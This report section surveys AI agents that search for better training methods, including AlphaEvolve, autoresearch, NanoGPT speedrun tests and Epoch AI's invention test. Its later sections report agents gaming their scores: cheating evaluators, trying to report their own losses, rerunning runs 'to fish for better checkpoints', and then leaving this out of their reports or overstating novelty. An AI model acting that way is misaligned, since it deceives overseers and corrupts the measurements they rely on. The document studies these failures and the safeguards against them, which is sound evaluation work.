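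Google has put several of AlphaEvolve's results to use. One, a scheduling rule, recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing resources. Another, a better way to split up a large matrix multiplication, made that operation 23 percent faster and cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 percent, which implies that the operation had taken about 5 percent of training time. Google DeepMind says that tuning such operations used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments.

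A 1 percent saving on a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP is 10²⁵ FLOP, half of what GPT-4 took to train. But if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Barnett assumes, their efficiency improves by another 1 percent about every three days. AlphaEvolve's savings come from running the same operations faster, so in the feasibility condition they add to the available compute and leave the gain G unchanged.

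By May 2026 Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design its TPU chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). The payments company Klarna had used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Schrödinger, which makes software for chemists, had sped up the training of its molecular models about fourfold. These gains are probably larger than Google's because engineers had tuned the code less beforehand. A company attempting the largest possible run would have tuned its code thoroughly, so Gemini's 1 percent gain is the better guide.

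### Three searches for better AI training

ASI-Evolve is one of three recent systems that search for improvements to AI training. *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, which was built at Meta and has two parts, AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design. Karpathy (2026) released the third, autoresearch, which is small enough to run on a single graphics chip (GPU).

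| Search | Amount tried | Small tests | Larger check | Main gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASI-Evolve, architecture | 1,350 candidates | 20 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters | 0.97 points on average |
| ASI-Evolve, reinforcement learning | 300 rounds | 4 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters | Up to 12.5 points on one mathematics test |
| AIRA-Compose | 11 agents, 24 hours | Millions of parameters | 350 million to 3 billion parameters | 2.4 and 3.8 percent higher accuracy |
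| autoresearch | About 700 experiments | 5 minutes on one GPU | A larger but still small model | 11 percent faster training |

In a standard transformer, the attention mechanism compares each token with all the earlier ones, so computation grows with the square of the text's length. ASI-Evolve searched for designs whose computation grows only in proportion to length, starting from DeltaNet, a human-designed example. Before each test, one language-model agent checked that the candidate obeyed the task's rules, and another repaired code that crashed. In a second test, using models with 340 million parameters, 105 candidates beat DeltaNet.

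Xu and colleagues then trained five of the 105 at 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. This took about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP per design, so the five runs together used over 20 times as much compute as the small tests of all 1,350 candidates. The best design averaged 52.01 on 16 tests, compared with 51.04 for DeltaNet and 51.38 for Mamba2, a newer human design. Its lead over DeltaNet was 1.52 points on the ten tests that had guided the search but only 0.25 on the other six, so much of the improvement may be specific to those ten tests. ASI-Evolve didn't write optimized GPU code for its designs, so they might run more slowly than human designs, which would reduce or cancel the saving in compute.

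The reinforcement learning search varied how a model learns from its successes and failures on mathematics problems. Ten candidates beat GRPO, a standard method, in the small tests, and three of them significantly improved results in every subject tested with the larger model. On one set of competition problems, the best candidate raised the score from 20 to 31.67 percent.

ASI-Evolve also searched for better ways to clean training data, without training any models during the search. It applied each cleaning method to 500 documents, and a language model compared 50 of them before and after cleaning, rating each from 1 to 10. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on the cleaned data averaged 44.13 on 18 tests, compared with 40.17 when trained on the original data. The gain was nearly 19 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. But the model trained on the original data scored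 27.49 on MMLU, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, so some of the gain may come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions.

According to bayesiansapien's *AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design* (2026), AIRA-Compose arranged three existing building blocks (attention, Mamba layers and simple layers called MLPs) in new orders. It produced 14 architectures that, at 1 billion parameters, consistently outperformed the architecture of Llama 3.2, a Meta model from 2024. One also improved 54 percent faster with scale than Llama 3.2 did. Such a difference could matter far more than a few points of accuracy because the advantage grows with the size of the run, but models of 3 billion parameters are much too small to show whether it lasts.

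AIRA-Design gave agents more freedom by having them write new attention mechanisms and whole training programs. On two tests with long documents, the new mechanisms came within 2.3 and 2.6 percent of the best human designs. On a benchmark made from autoresearch, a training program written by an agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 beat the best published result.

### Is autoresearch more than automated tuning?

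In autoresearch, an agent edits a file of about 630 lines that contains a small language model and its training procedure. It trains the model for five minutes, keeps the change if the result improves, discards it otherwise, and tries again. A person writes only the instructions, in plain English. Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy left the agent running for two days, during which it completed 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Together, the improvements made training a larger model 11 percent faster.

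If every test used one H100 for five minutes, the search took about 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which Colossus 2 could perform in a fraction of a second. At Barnett's rate, everyone working on algorithms would together take about five weeks to produce an 11 percent gain. That is a good result for two days of searching with little compute, provided the changes also help much larger models.

People disagree about whether this is more than older automated machine learning, or AutoML, in which a program tunes hyperparameters or chooses between network designs. Garry's List shows the changes from a shorter run, in which the agent kept 15 of 83. Most adjust a number, such as the optimizer's step size, and an ordinary tuning program could have found these if told which numbers to vary. One change halved the amount of text in each batch, which allows more updates in five minutes but might not help in a longer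 training run.

On the other hand, nobody had to tell the agent which numbers to vary, and it could have rewritten any line in the file. In conventional searches, experts have to define the options again for every new task. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026), a language model did this instead, designing a network and then marking the pieces that a conventional search could swap. Language models alone found strong designs quickly but soon stopped improving, and then switching to conventional search brought further gains. All five models tested could design a good starting network, but only the more capable ones could define a useful set of options.

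The improvements autoresearch found therefore look a lot like AutoML's results. The novelty is that the agent decided what to change, which saves human work more clearly than it saves compute.

### Dividing the work among several agents

Running agents in parallel saves time but not necessarily money. Farahbakhsh and colleagues compared one agent with four on a scheduling problem, with five runs of each. Four agents found good solutions sooner, but the results did not clearly differ for the same spending on language models. For an AGI project, extra agents would help meet a deadline but would not reduce the compute needed for the search.

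Parallel agents usually share an archive. In AgentDiscover, a system built by Farahbakhsh and colleagues, the archive is a database of every idea, candidate and lesson so far, and the connections between them. When the researchers replaced the database with ordinary files, a new agent needed 1.4 times as many language-model calls before it could submit its first candidate.

Agents can also have separate roles. ASI-Evolve has a Researcher that proposes a design, an Engineer that tests it and an Analyzer that turns the full results into a short report for later rounds. AgentDiscover has an optional *meta agent*, which reads the other agents' reasoning and writes advice for later agents. In 15 comparisons from identical starting points, agents given this advice beat the previous best score within two attempts 73 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for agents without it.

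Good notes matter most when few tests can be run. *RecRSI* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026) searched for better recommendation algorithms, which predict what a customer will choose next, with at most 12 training runs per search. Its four proposing agents share one record. The first agent combines changes, the second refines an existing design, the third looks for unexplored directions, and the fourth designs tests that could disprove an explanation.

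In one search, the agents' second design improved the score by training the algorithm to rate chosen items well above the others. In the third round, the agents tested whether this design had helped only because it gave more weight to difficult examples. They replaced its training goal with one that did only that, and the score fell from 0.3705 to 0.3438. In the fourth round, they restored the second design's goal and changed how the algorithm calculated its ratings, which raised the score to 0.4097. The agents used the third result to decide what to try next, whereas AutoML-Zero would have recorded it only as a low score.

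### When agents settle on the same ideas

A shared archive can also narrow a search, because every agent reads the same lessons. Copies of one language model start with the same prior, so they are likely to think of the same ideas first. In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues measured this effect with nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*).

The agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The score was 0 if the strong model did no better than the weaker one and 1 if it did as well as it would have with correct labels. Each agent worked separately but could post findings to a forum and share code. In one version, all nine chose their own starting points. In the other, each received a different and deliberately vague suggestion, such as using tools for examining a model's internal workings or giving some training examples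 more weight.

Wen and colleagues sorted the ideas into eleven families and measured their diversity by the Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of agents working on family i. For nine agents, H is about 3.2 bits if each works on a different family, about 1.6 bits if they are evenly divided among three families, and 0 if they all work on the same one.

Without suggestions, the agents soon concentrated on a few families of methods, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. With suggestions, they kept trying diverse methods, improved faster and reached a score of 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Two human researchers had reached only 0.23 with earlier methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), even the agents without suggestions scored almost three times as high as the humans. More detailed guidance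 did harm, because agents given a fixed order of work could no longer run small experiments before committing to larger ones.

The number of candidates in the feasibility condition can therefore overstate how much a search has explored. Nine agents that all refine self-training may produce hundreds of candidates without testing a second idea. A few sentences of human direction fixed most of this problem, but the people who wrote them already knew which directions were worth separating. Choosing directions may be harder in a field where nobody knows what the missing algorithm looks like.

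The agents' methods also did not always work as well outside the setting where they were found. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, but the second-best made programming results worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods in Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. In a later study on making models safer, Anthropic found that the best method still worked on a model 4.5 times larger.

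### Elaborate search rules or one capable agent?

A *harness* is the set of rules that chooses parents, fills prompts and divides the budget. Developers have made harnesses more elaborate over time, but they usually test each one only a few times, so luck can look like progress. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 harnesses on three mathematical problems, using four models with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters. In each comparison, every harness could generate the same number of candidates. The experiment used more than 3.1 million candidates in total.

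No harness reliably beat the baseline, a very simple method that always prompted for changes to the best program so far. The most successful harness did the same thing 80 percent of the time and otherwise chose a parent at random from all earlier programs. Its advantage was not significant after correcting for the number of harnesses tested (p = 0.678, compared with 0.023 before correction), since one harness in 30 will often do that well by chance. The full version of OpenEvolve, an open-source system modeled on AlphaEvolve, came last.

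Stopping weak searches early helped more. Gupta and colleagues started 12 searches with different harnesses, then narrowed them to the best five, then two, then one as the runs progressed. With the same total budget, this raised the average score from the baseline's 84.35 percent to 85.75 percent.

In all these harnesses, fixed rules determine the model's input, and the model writes one candidate at a time. AgentDiscover lets a single agent run the search. The agent looks up earlier attempts, does experiments, writes tools and decides when to submit a candidate. Farahbakhsh and colleagues compared it with four other systems on a task that Anthropic once gave to job applicants. The task is to make a program run in as few processor cycles as possible. All the systems used Claude Opus 5.

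| Spending on the model | OpenEvolve | EvoX | CORAL | AgentDiscover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | 1,248 | 1,225 | 1,257 | 1,016 |
| $50 | 1,213 | 1,153 | 1,214 | 976 |
| $100 | 1,174 | 1,098 | 1,148 | 960 |

AgentDiscover did better with $25 than any of the others did with $100. These results come from single runs, but AgentDiscover also had the best average on each of the nine tasks with repeated runs. Its programs would also have won seven past programming contests against the original human competitors.

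Giving the agent control can't be the whole explanation, because CORAL also does that and did worse than EvoX, which chooses parents by rules that it revises during the search. AgentDiscover also has a lot of its own machinery, including the database and a server that sends the agent a progress message after each submission. When an agent runs out of ideas, AgentDiscover replaces it with a new one that inherits the database. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that these restarts made further improvement more likely after a search had stalled.

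*Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reached a different conclusion. In its system, EvoTrias, a coding agent writes each candidate with complete freedom, but separate software chooses the parents and manages the shared notes. Letting the agent control those choices too lowered the scores and raised the cost. EvoTrias spent about 64 percent less on language-model use than CORAL did with four agents. Neither group tested its system against the other's, so it remains unclear whether the agent or separate software should direct the search. Both groups found that an agent able to experiment before submitting does better than a model that writes each candidate in one step.

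None of these comparisons involved training language models. In that setting, tests can easily use more compute than the agents do, so the best search method would be the one that needs the fewest tests, even if its agents think much more between tests.

### The need for a cheap and trustworthy score

All these systems depend on a program that scores candidates without human help, which can be hard to write even for experts. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians and other specialists using AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months discovering unstated constraints and adjusting the scoring before the system produced valid solutions.

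A search will also exploit mistakes in how programs are scored, and better search systems are more likely to find them. One signal-processing benchmark that several groups had used allowed programs to score well without solving the problem. AgentDiscover scored 0.9259 on it, far ahead of the other systems, but only 0.7948 after Farahbakhsh and colleagues corrected the benchmark.

Wen and colleagues tried to make their tests hard to cheat, but the agents still cheated. One ignored the weak teacher and used the most common answer to a mathematics problem, because that answer was usually right. Another, asked to predict whether a program was correct, ran the program. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries. Limiting submissions prevented such tricks only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours of work, which would have made the search much less useful. Ai and colleagues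 hide the evaluator's code and block the agent from reading it, but this doesn't help when the score rewards the wrong thing.

Loss on unseen text is a convenient score for AI training because it takes little compute to measure and is fairly hard to fake, but it can't replace the much longer tests that AGI would need. If each of autoresearch's 700 experiments took a month instead of five minutes, running them one after another would take 58 years.

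## How well AI agents find better training methods in controlled tests

Developers of search systems usually choose their own problems and report their best results. A controlled test gives many models the same starting code, chips and rules, so failures count as well as successes. If people have already worked on the problem, the test can also compare agents with them.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

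Several of these tests use the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition that began in May 2024. Contestants use eight H100 GPUs to train a language model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and try to reach a loss of 3.28 on unseen web text as quickly as possible. That loss is equivalent to giving the right token, out of about 50,000 possible tokens, a probability of about 1 in 27.

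Contestants can change the architecture, the optimizer, the hyperparameters and the code that runs on the chips. By March 2026 they had set 78 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 86 seconds. At 40 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, an 86-second run takes about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly half the compute used to train AlexNet.

Some records matter far more than others. Muon, the optimizer that Moonshot AI later adapted for Kimi K2, came out of the speedrun in October 2024 and cut the training time by 21 percent. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) calls such contributions deep because they required theoretical insight or a new architectural idea, and contrasts them with shallow ones, such as lowering a limit on the network's outputs from 30 to 15. Many other records borrowed techniques that already worked elsewhere.

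### Results from 18 models

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) describes 153 runs the company carried out with 18 models. The runs used a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time, which mainly rewards better optimizers. The agents started from a tuned recipe that needed 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600. Each agent had eight Nvidia H200 chips and no internet access, and was instructed to keep lowering the number of steps without asking for help.

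| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Days of work | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 36% |
| Grok 4.5 | 3,160 | 3,120 | 2.7 | 25% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 8% |

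For most models, Prime Intellect started at least three runs and continued only the most promising one after about a day. Two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps at that point, so Fable 5's lead of 35 steps over Opus 5 after 24 hours could easily be luck. Its final lead of 194 steps is more convincing, although Fable 5 also worked three times as long as Opus 5.

Fable 5's recipe needs 17 percent fewer steps than the starting recipe. If each step takes as much computation as before, that is a compute-equivalent gain of 1.21, compared with 1.27 for the human record. At Barnett's rate, a gain of 1.21 is about two months of progress. If its chips ran throughout at 40 percent utilization, the search used about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which Colossus 2 could perform in two seconds. The new recipe would save that much computation in a single training run that would take 1.4 × 10²² FLOP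 with the starting recipe, if the 17 percent saving held at that size.

None of the agents found a fundamentally new method. Their best recipes combined familiar kinds of change, such as limiting how large parameters and updates can get, keeping the step size large for more of the run, and averaging the parameters near the end. Removing access to research papers seemed to make the agents slightly more creative, but they still found nothing fundamentally new.

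### What separated strong models from weak ones

Nearly all the models proposed the same winning ideas. The weaker models often discarded them after a single bad run or treated a crash in their own code as evidence against the idea. Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful way of normalizing updates because of its own bugs.

Stronger models reran borderline tests with three *seeds*, the numbers that fix a run's random choices, and used eight only when the likely benefit justified it. They also revisited earlier results, since a change that does nothing in one recipe may help in another. Opus 5 set a new record by retuning an optimizer setting after the rest of the recipe had changed. Kimi K3 removed two parts of its previous record recipe when a new normalization made them useless. After Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it tested pairs of changes that hurt results separately but improved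 them together.

Some agents avoided some training runs by building small simulations first. When one optimizer performed very badly, Kimi K3 reproduced the failure on a simple mathematical problem. It found that the optimizer's updates had become almost unrelated to the direction that lowered the loss, and it fixed the code. The fix cut the loss from 4.79 to 3.57. Muon reached about 3.31, so the agent still dropped the idea, but only after testing a working version.

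These skills of careful experimentation matter for the feasibility condition because they reduce the number of tests a search needs. In Prime Intellect's comparison, the ranking barely changed when every model had the same number of experiments instead of the same number of hours. The better models therefore learned more from each experiment.

### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR defined an agent's *expenditure horizon* as the budget at which the agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the researchers on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

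METR first estimated what it costs for people to make training faster. Two leading contributors to the speedrun recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together made training 9.8 percent faster, or about 14 hours per percentage point. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record, then raised those estimates because they were lower than the contributors' own. It settled on about 16 hours per percentage point, or $2,500 at $150 an hour. Copied ideas took about an eighth as much effort per point as original ones, partly because someone else had already done the research.

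If s(B) is the percentage speedup an agent achieves with a budget of B dollars, the horizon is the budget at which

s(B) = B / 2,500

METR gave agents built on six models up to $10,000 each to cover the model's costs and the use of 32 H100s. The agents started from the 86-second record. Claude Opus 4.8 had a horizon of about $3,300, equivalent to 22 hours of human work, and GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both had horizons of zero.

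The last two had seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested their solutions. METR ran each solution reported as an improvement at least 40 times. The separate gains reported for Opus 4.8 add up to about 2 percent, but its final recipe was only about 1.5 percent faster. For GPT-5.5, the figures are about 1.65 and 1 percent. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's overall gain and half of GPT-5.5's, or speedups of 0.9 and 0.5 percent. The maintainer rejected the other changes as too brittle or ineffective, and thought most of the acceptable ones were less useful for other models.

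These dollar figures depend heavily on the assumed cost of human progress. If a 1 percent gain cost people $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would fall to $120, and if it cost them $10,000, the horizon would rise to $14,400. The comparison also includes the cost of human labor but not of the chips people use, while experiments took 70 to 90 percent of most agents' budgets. A more economical agent would have had a longer horizon, though METR doubts that it would have reached a much larger speedup. By METR's figures, the first $3,300 gave Opus 4.8 a gain of about 1.3 percent, and the remaining $6,700 added about 0.2 percentage points.

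### The apple-picking model

Why would an agent do well with a little money and badly with a lot? Cunningham and Shetty, who both work at METR, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. An agent is a cheap robot that can reach only the lower branches, while people can reach the whole tree but work more slowly. The share of apples left on the tree is

λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

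Here λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which humans and agents find apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones.

Suppose agents can find 30 percent of all improvements, and find them ten times as fast per dollar as people do. Suppose also that people would find 63 percent of all improvements with $1 million.

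| Budget | Left over with people only | Left over with agents only |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 90% | 81% |
| $340,000 | 71% | 71% |
| $1 million | 37% | 70% |

In this example, the expenditure horizon is $340,000. Running the agent again with another $340,000 would find only one more percent of the improvements. The best way to spend $1 million is to put about $135,000 into agents and the rest into people, because beyond that point the agents' returns fall below the human level. This split leaves 33 percent of the improvements unfound, compared with 37 percent from spending it all on people.

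The model also explains why results depend on the starting point. Opus 4.8 cut the number of steps by 8 percent in Prime Intellect's test but the training time by only 1.5 percent in METR's, even though METR gave it four times as many chips. The two tests measure different things, but the most likely reason for the smaller gain is that METR started from a recipe that people, and occasionally AI systems, had already improved 78 times, so most of the easy improvements had been made.

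Cunningham and Shetty therefore expect each new generation of AI models to produce a one-time jump in efficiency, after which progress returns to the rate people can sustain. Other models of automated research usually treat AI as a permanent multiplier of human effort or a full replacement for it, and so predict a lasting acceleration. The difference is large for an AGI project, because if the apple-picking model is right, extra search compute soon stops raising the gain G unless the agents improve.

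That could still lead to runaway progress, because better agents can find more improvements in AI training, which produce better agents. Cunningham and Shetty measure an agent's ability by METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete. Progress would become explosive if each doubling of that horizon let agents find enough improvements to more than double it again in the next generation. Whether this happens depends on how many improvements are just beyond what current agents can find. They guess that pre-training, the large first stage of training on text, has relatively few easy improvements, because testing whether a change works at scale takes so much time and compute.

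This deliberately simple model leaves out the possibility that a human discovery creates new easy improvements, as Muon did by giving later contestants a new optimizer to tune. It also assumes a fixed limit on what an agent can find, which fits Fable 5's results only loosely. Fable 5 removed 280 steps on the first day and another 284 over the next 7.7 days. Its daily rate fell by a factor of more than seven, but it had not clearly stopped finding improvements.

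### Tests of invention

In a speedrun, an agent can see after every run whether the score improved, and many small changes add up. Inventing a method may require a long period with no improvement. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported a test designed to measure whether agents can invent methods. The test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), required agents to match a recent human invention that their models had never seen.

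The invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a *post-training* method in which a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. Post-training covers the later stages that turn a raw language model into a useful one. Each agent received 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to beat, but had no internet access.

By a generous count, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain. However, it slowed training, and at similar elapsed times the part of the method that followed the rules achieved only 15 percent. That smaller gain seemed to come from copying methods the agent already had access to. In the longer report of the same name, Owen (2026) puts Claude Fable 5's result at 2 percent of SDPO's gain, which is effectively no improvement.

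Fable 5 closed 82 percent of the gap in the speedrun with about 1,700 GPU-hours, fewer than Epoch AI gave it, so a shortage of total compute can't explain why it did worse in Epoch AI's test. But that test has covered only one invention so far. Each post-training experiment also probably took longer than a speedrun trial, so the agents may have had fewer chances to learn from their mistakes.

Newer models did better, but not by inventing new methods. SDPO was probably in the training data of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and both showed signs of knowing it. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 also tried to build it, but gave up after several failed experiments. In another trial, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the SDPO paper. None of these attempts matched the original result. An agent that already has the right idea doesn't need to search for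 it, so some of the shortfall must come from difficulty implementing and testing it.

Results were similar on MLS-Bench, a broader benchmark with 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning. In each task, an agent must improve one component and show that the improvement works in other settings and at other scales. Current agents were far from reliably beating methods designed by people, and they found it easier to tune methods than to invent new ones.

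These tasks still specify what the agent should improve and how to measure it. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that much of AI research has no such measure. In a July 2026 study, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions from two unpublished research papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), the authors clearly rejected them, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

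One question was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was how to detect faults in a certain type of neural network. According to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese republication of a Nature Portfolio article, the system used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of computing for each question. It could search the internet, start other agents and run simulated peer review.

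The system handled the engineering well. It ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck on errors and reviewed the relevant literature competently. But it chose a hypothesis too early and didn't go back far enough when a method failed. Instead it kept narrowing its claims until little of interest remained. It judged its own work too leniently and left a lot of time and compute unused.

The agents' unspent compute suggests that a larger budget may not make up for poor judgment. Some experts think a stricter harness would solve part of the problem, and the team is still improving its harness. Two questions are also too few to estimate a success rate. The pattern extends beyond AI research, though. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reports that 900 AI agents organized into 35 laboratories produced rigorous science that was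 less novel than human work and still needed human guidance.

### How noise and cheating turn into progress

An agent that tries many useless changes will find some that appear to work. Prime Intellect accepts a record only if the recipe's average loss over eight training runs is below 3.27859, instead of 3.28. A useless change then has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing.

A result that improbable would be about 3.1 standard errors from the average, so the margin of 0.00141 implies that single runs have a standard deviation of about 0.0013. If an agent tested 20 useless changes once each, the best would on average look 1.9 standard deviations, or 0.0024, better than the original, which is more than the margin. With eight runs for each change, the best would look only about 0.0009 better on average and would usually fall short of the margin.

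Repeating every test eight times makes the search take eight times as much compute, so the better agents did this only for promising changes. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself instead of relying on the estimate in its instructions, which was slightly too high, and most of these runs ended near the top of the ranking. In 42 runs, the agent also found that the same recipe gives slightly different results even with the same seed, because GPUs don't repeat calculations exactly. This variation is much smaller than the difference between seeds, so comparing two recipes on the same seed gives a clearer result for the same compute.

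In Epoch AI's test, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs to get better scores by chance. Their records showed that they knew this would be misleading. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model with better scores. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out of its own.

Both reports also described the agents' mechanisms in detail without making clear that the mechanisms had little effect or came from existing work. An automatic check can catch a false score but can't easily catch an exaggerated claim of novelty. Owen and Bye point out that people would have to check all the research, which removes part of the benefit of automating it.

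Other tricks exploit the rules of the test. Agents in METR's early trials tried to report their own training times and losses, or to start from a model they had already trained, so METR moved the clock and the final test into files the agents couldn't edit. An agent now must submit the model's raw predictions, and protected code calculates the loss. Before the clock starts, a check confirms that the model is untrained.

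Earlier versions of Prime Intellect's test had similar problems. Some models kept adding runs until they passed the statistical test, so the company fixed the number of runs and their seeds. Another AI system then checked every run each hour. It produced hundreds of reports without finding any cheating, and the company eventually turned it off.

A human reviewer is still useful when the rules have gaps. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar competition to train a small image-recognition network, with final scores based on 200 runs of each solution. Fable achieved the best result with real improvements, but it also exploited gaps in the rules. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gained mostly by shortening the training schedule from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75.

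Hidden tests prevent an agent from fitting its method to the examples it can see. In its tests of automated researchers, Anthropic always scored methods on data the agents had not used. For the programming questions, it also balanced true and false answers at every level of difficulty, so a model couldn't guess the answer from how hard a question looked.

These precautions make some positive results believable. In June 2026 the company Recursive announced the best results so far on three benchmarks, including small-model training speed and language-model training with a fixed budget. *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) explains that the company's system checks for cheating and chance variation before counting an improvement. Automated research can therefore produce real gains, but some of its compute has to go to confirming them.

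### What laboratories report about their own research

AI companies can observe agents working on much larger systems than outsiders can test. OpenAI has disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained the smaller model Luna from a rather vague request, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*. This shows that an agent can carry out a major stage of training a commercial model with little direction. But running an established procedure is different from inventing a better one, and one success is not enough to estimate how often agents fail at this task.

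PostTrainBench is a public test of the same skill. Agents have ten hours on one H100 to build a whole post-training procedure and improve a small model. According to *ImportAI 449*, an issue of the AI research newsletter Import AI, the findings show that agents can do the work, though not as well as people.

Much of what companies publish about AI agents covers how much they are used. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's research organization records 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every eight hours of human labor. One in ten researchers uses more than $7,000 worth of AI a day at customer prices. These figures show that researchers find agents worth using, but they are weak evidence of how much faster the research goes.

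The measured benefit tends to be smaller when the measure is closer to results. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had led its staff to add eight times as much code. Staff estimated that their productivity had risen about fourfold, and a separate METR study found a self-reported gain of about twofold. People may misjudge their own productivity, so even the lowest figure is uncertain.

Success rates on real tasks are more informative. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI released in November. OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and succeeded in 79 percent of checks on training runs, but they failed 75 percent of complex programming tasks for the software that runs finished models. OpenAI chose the tasks and the standard for success, so other companies'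 figures may not be comparable. But OpenAI was probably not trying only to impress people, since it published the 75 percent failure rate.

In June 2026 Anthropic reported a similar division of labor, in which Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach and people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. That percentage may make the research look closer to full automation than it is, because it counts the decision to try a new architecture the same as the choice of which of two step sizes to test next. If the few decisions left to people are the most important ones, they could still determine how fast research progresses.

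### A lasting gap, narrow tests or a temporary lag?

The newest models are improving at tasks where the goal is to raise a score. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, December 2, 2026) gives results for 13 models on 45 research tasks. A score of 0 means no improvement over the starting method, and 100 is the theoretical maximum. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 29.7 and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 27.4. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 24.9.

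Progress on a text-compression task has been faster. The agent has 24 hours and one H100 to compress a large text file as much as possible. This is closely related to language modeling because a better predictor needs fewer bits to store the text. On Vals AI's *RSI Index*, Fable 5.1 produced a file 9 percent larger than the one produced by NNCP, a specialized neural-network compressor. Fable 5.2's file was 0.6 percent larger than NNCP's, at a cost of $443.

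Agents are still weakest at improving pre-training, which matters most for the feasibility condition because it normally takes most of the compute in a large run. No model averaged more than 6.2 on RSI Bench's pre-training tasks. The scale somewhat exaggerates this weakness. On tasks where the best possible score is a loss of zero, no method can come close, because text can't be predicted perfectly. RSI Bench also allows at most 12 H100-hours per attempt, less than the agents in Prime Intellect's study could use in two hours.

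The lack of new methods may be a product of such narrow tests, since an agent that has to keep lowering a score has little reason to pursue an idea that makes the score worse at first. Prime Intellect was unsure whether the speedrun's format or the models' ability was responsible. People invented Muon while working on the speedrun, so the format does not rule out invention, but invention may be rare. Cunningham and Shetty name three deep contributions to the speedrun, and METR estimates that people spent about 1,650 hours on it, or 550 hours per deep contribution. The longest agent run lasted 209 hours. All 153 runs together probably lasted longer than the human effort, but each agent worked alone and couldn't build on what the others had found.

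The speedrun evidence is therefore consistent with the ability being either missing or just uncommon. The failures in the study by Kirgis and colleagues are harder to attribute to narrow tests, because the agents settled on an idea too early even though the questions were open-ended. But the system used Opus 4.8, which closed less than half as much of the speedrun gap as Fable 5 did, so these failures are weak evidence about the models of December 2026.

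These tests suggest that agents have so far improved faster at tuning training methods than at inventing them, and that a forecast based on speedrun scores alone would overestimate what agents can contribute. None of the tests comes close to showing that agents will never invent new methods. Someone planning an AGI project now could reasonably count on agents to refine a known training method, but not to find a new one.

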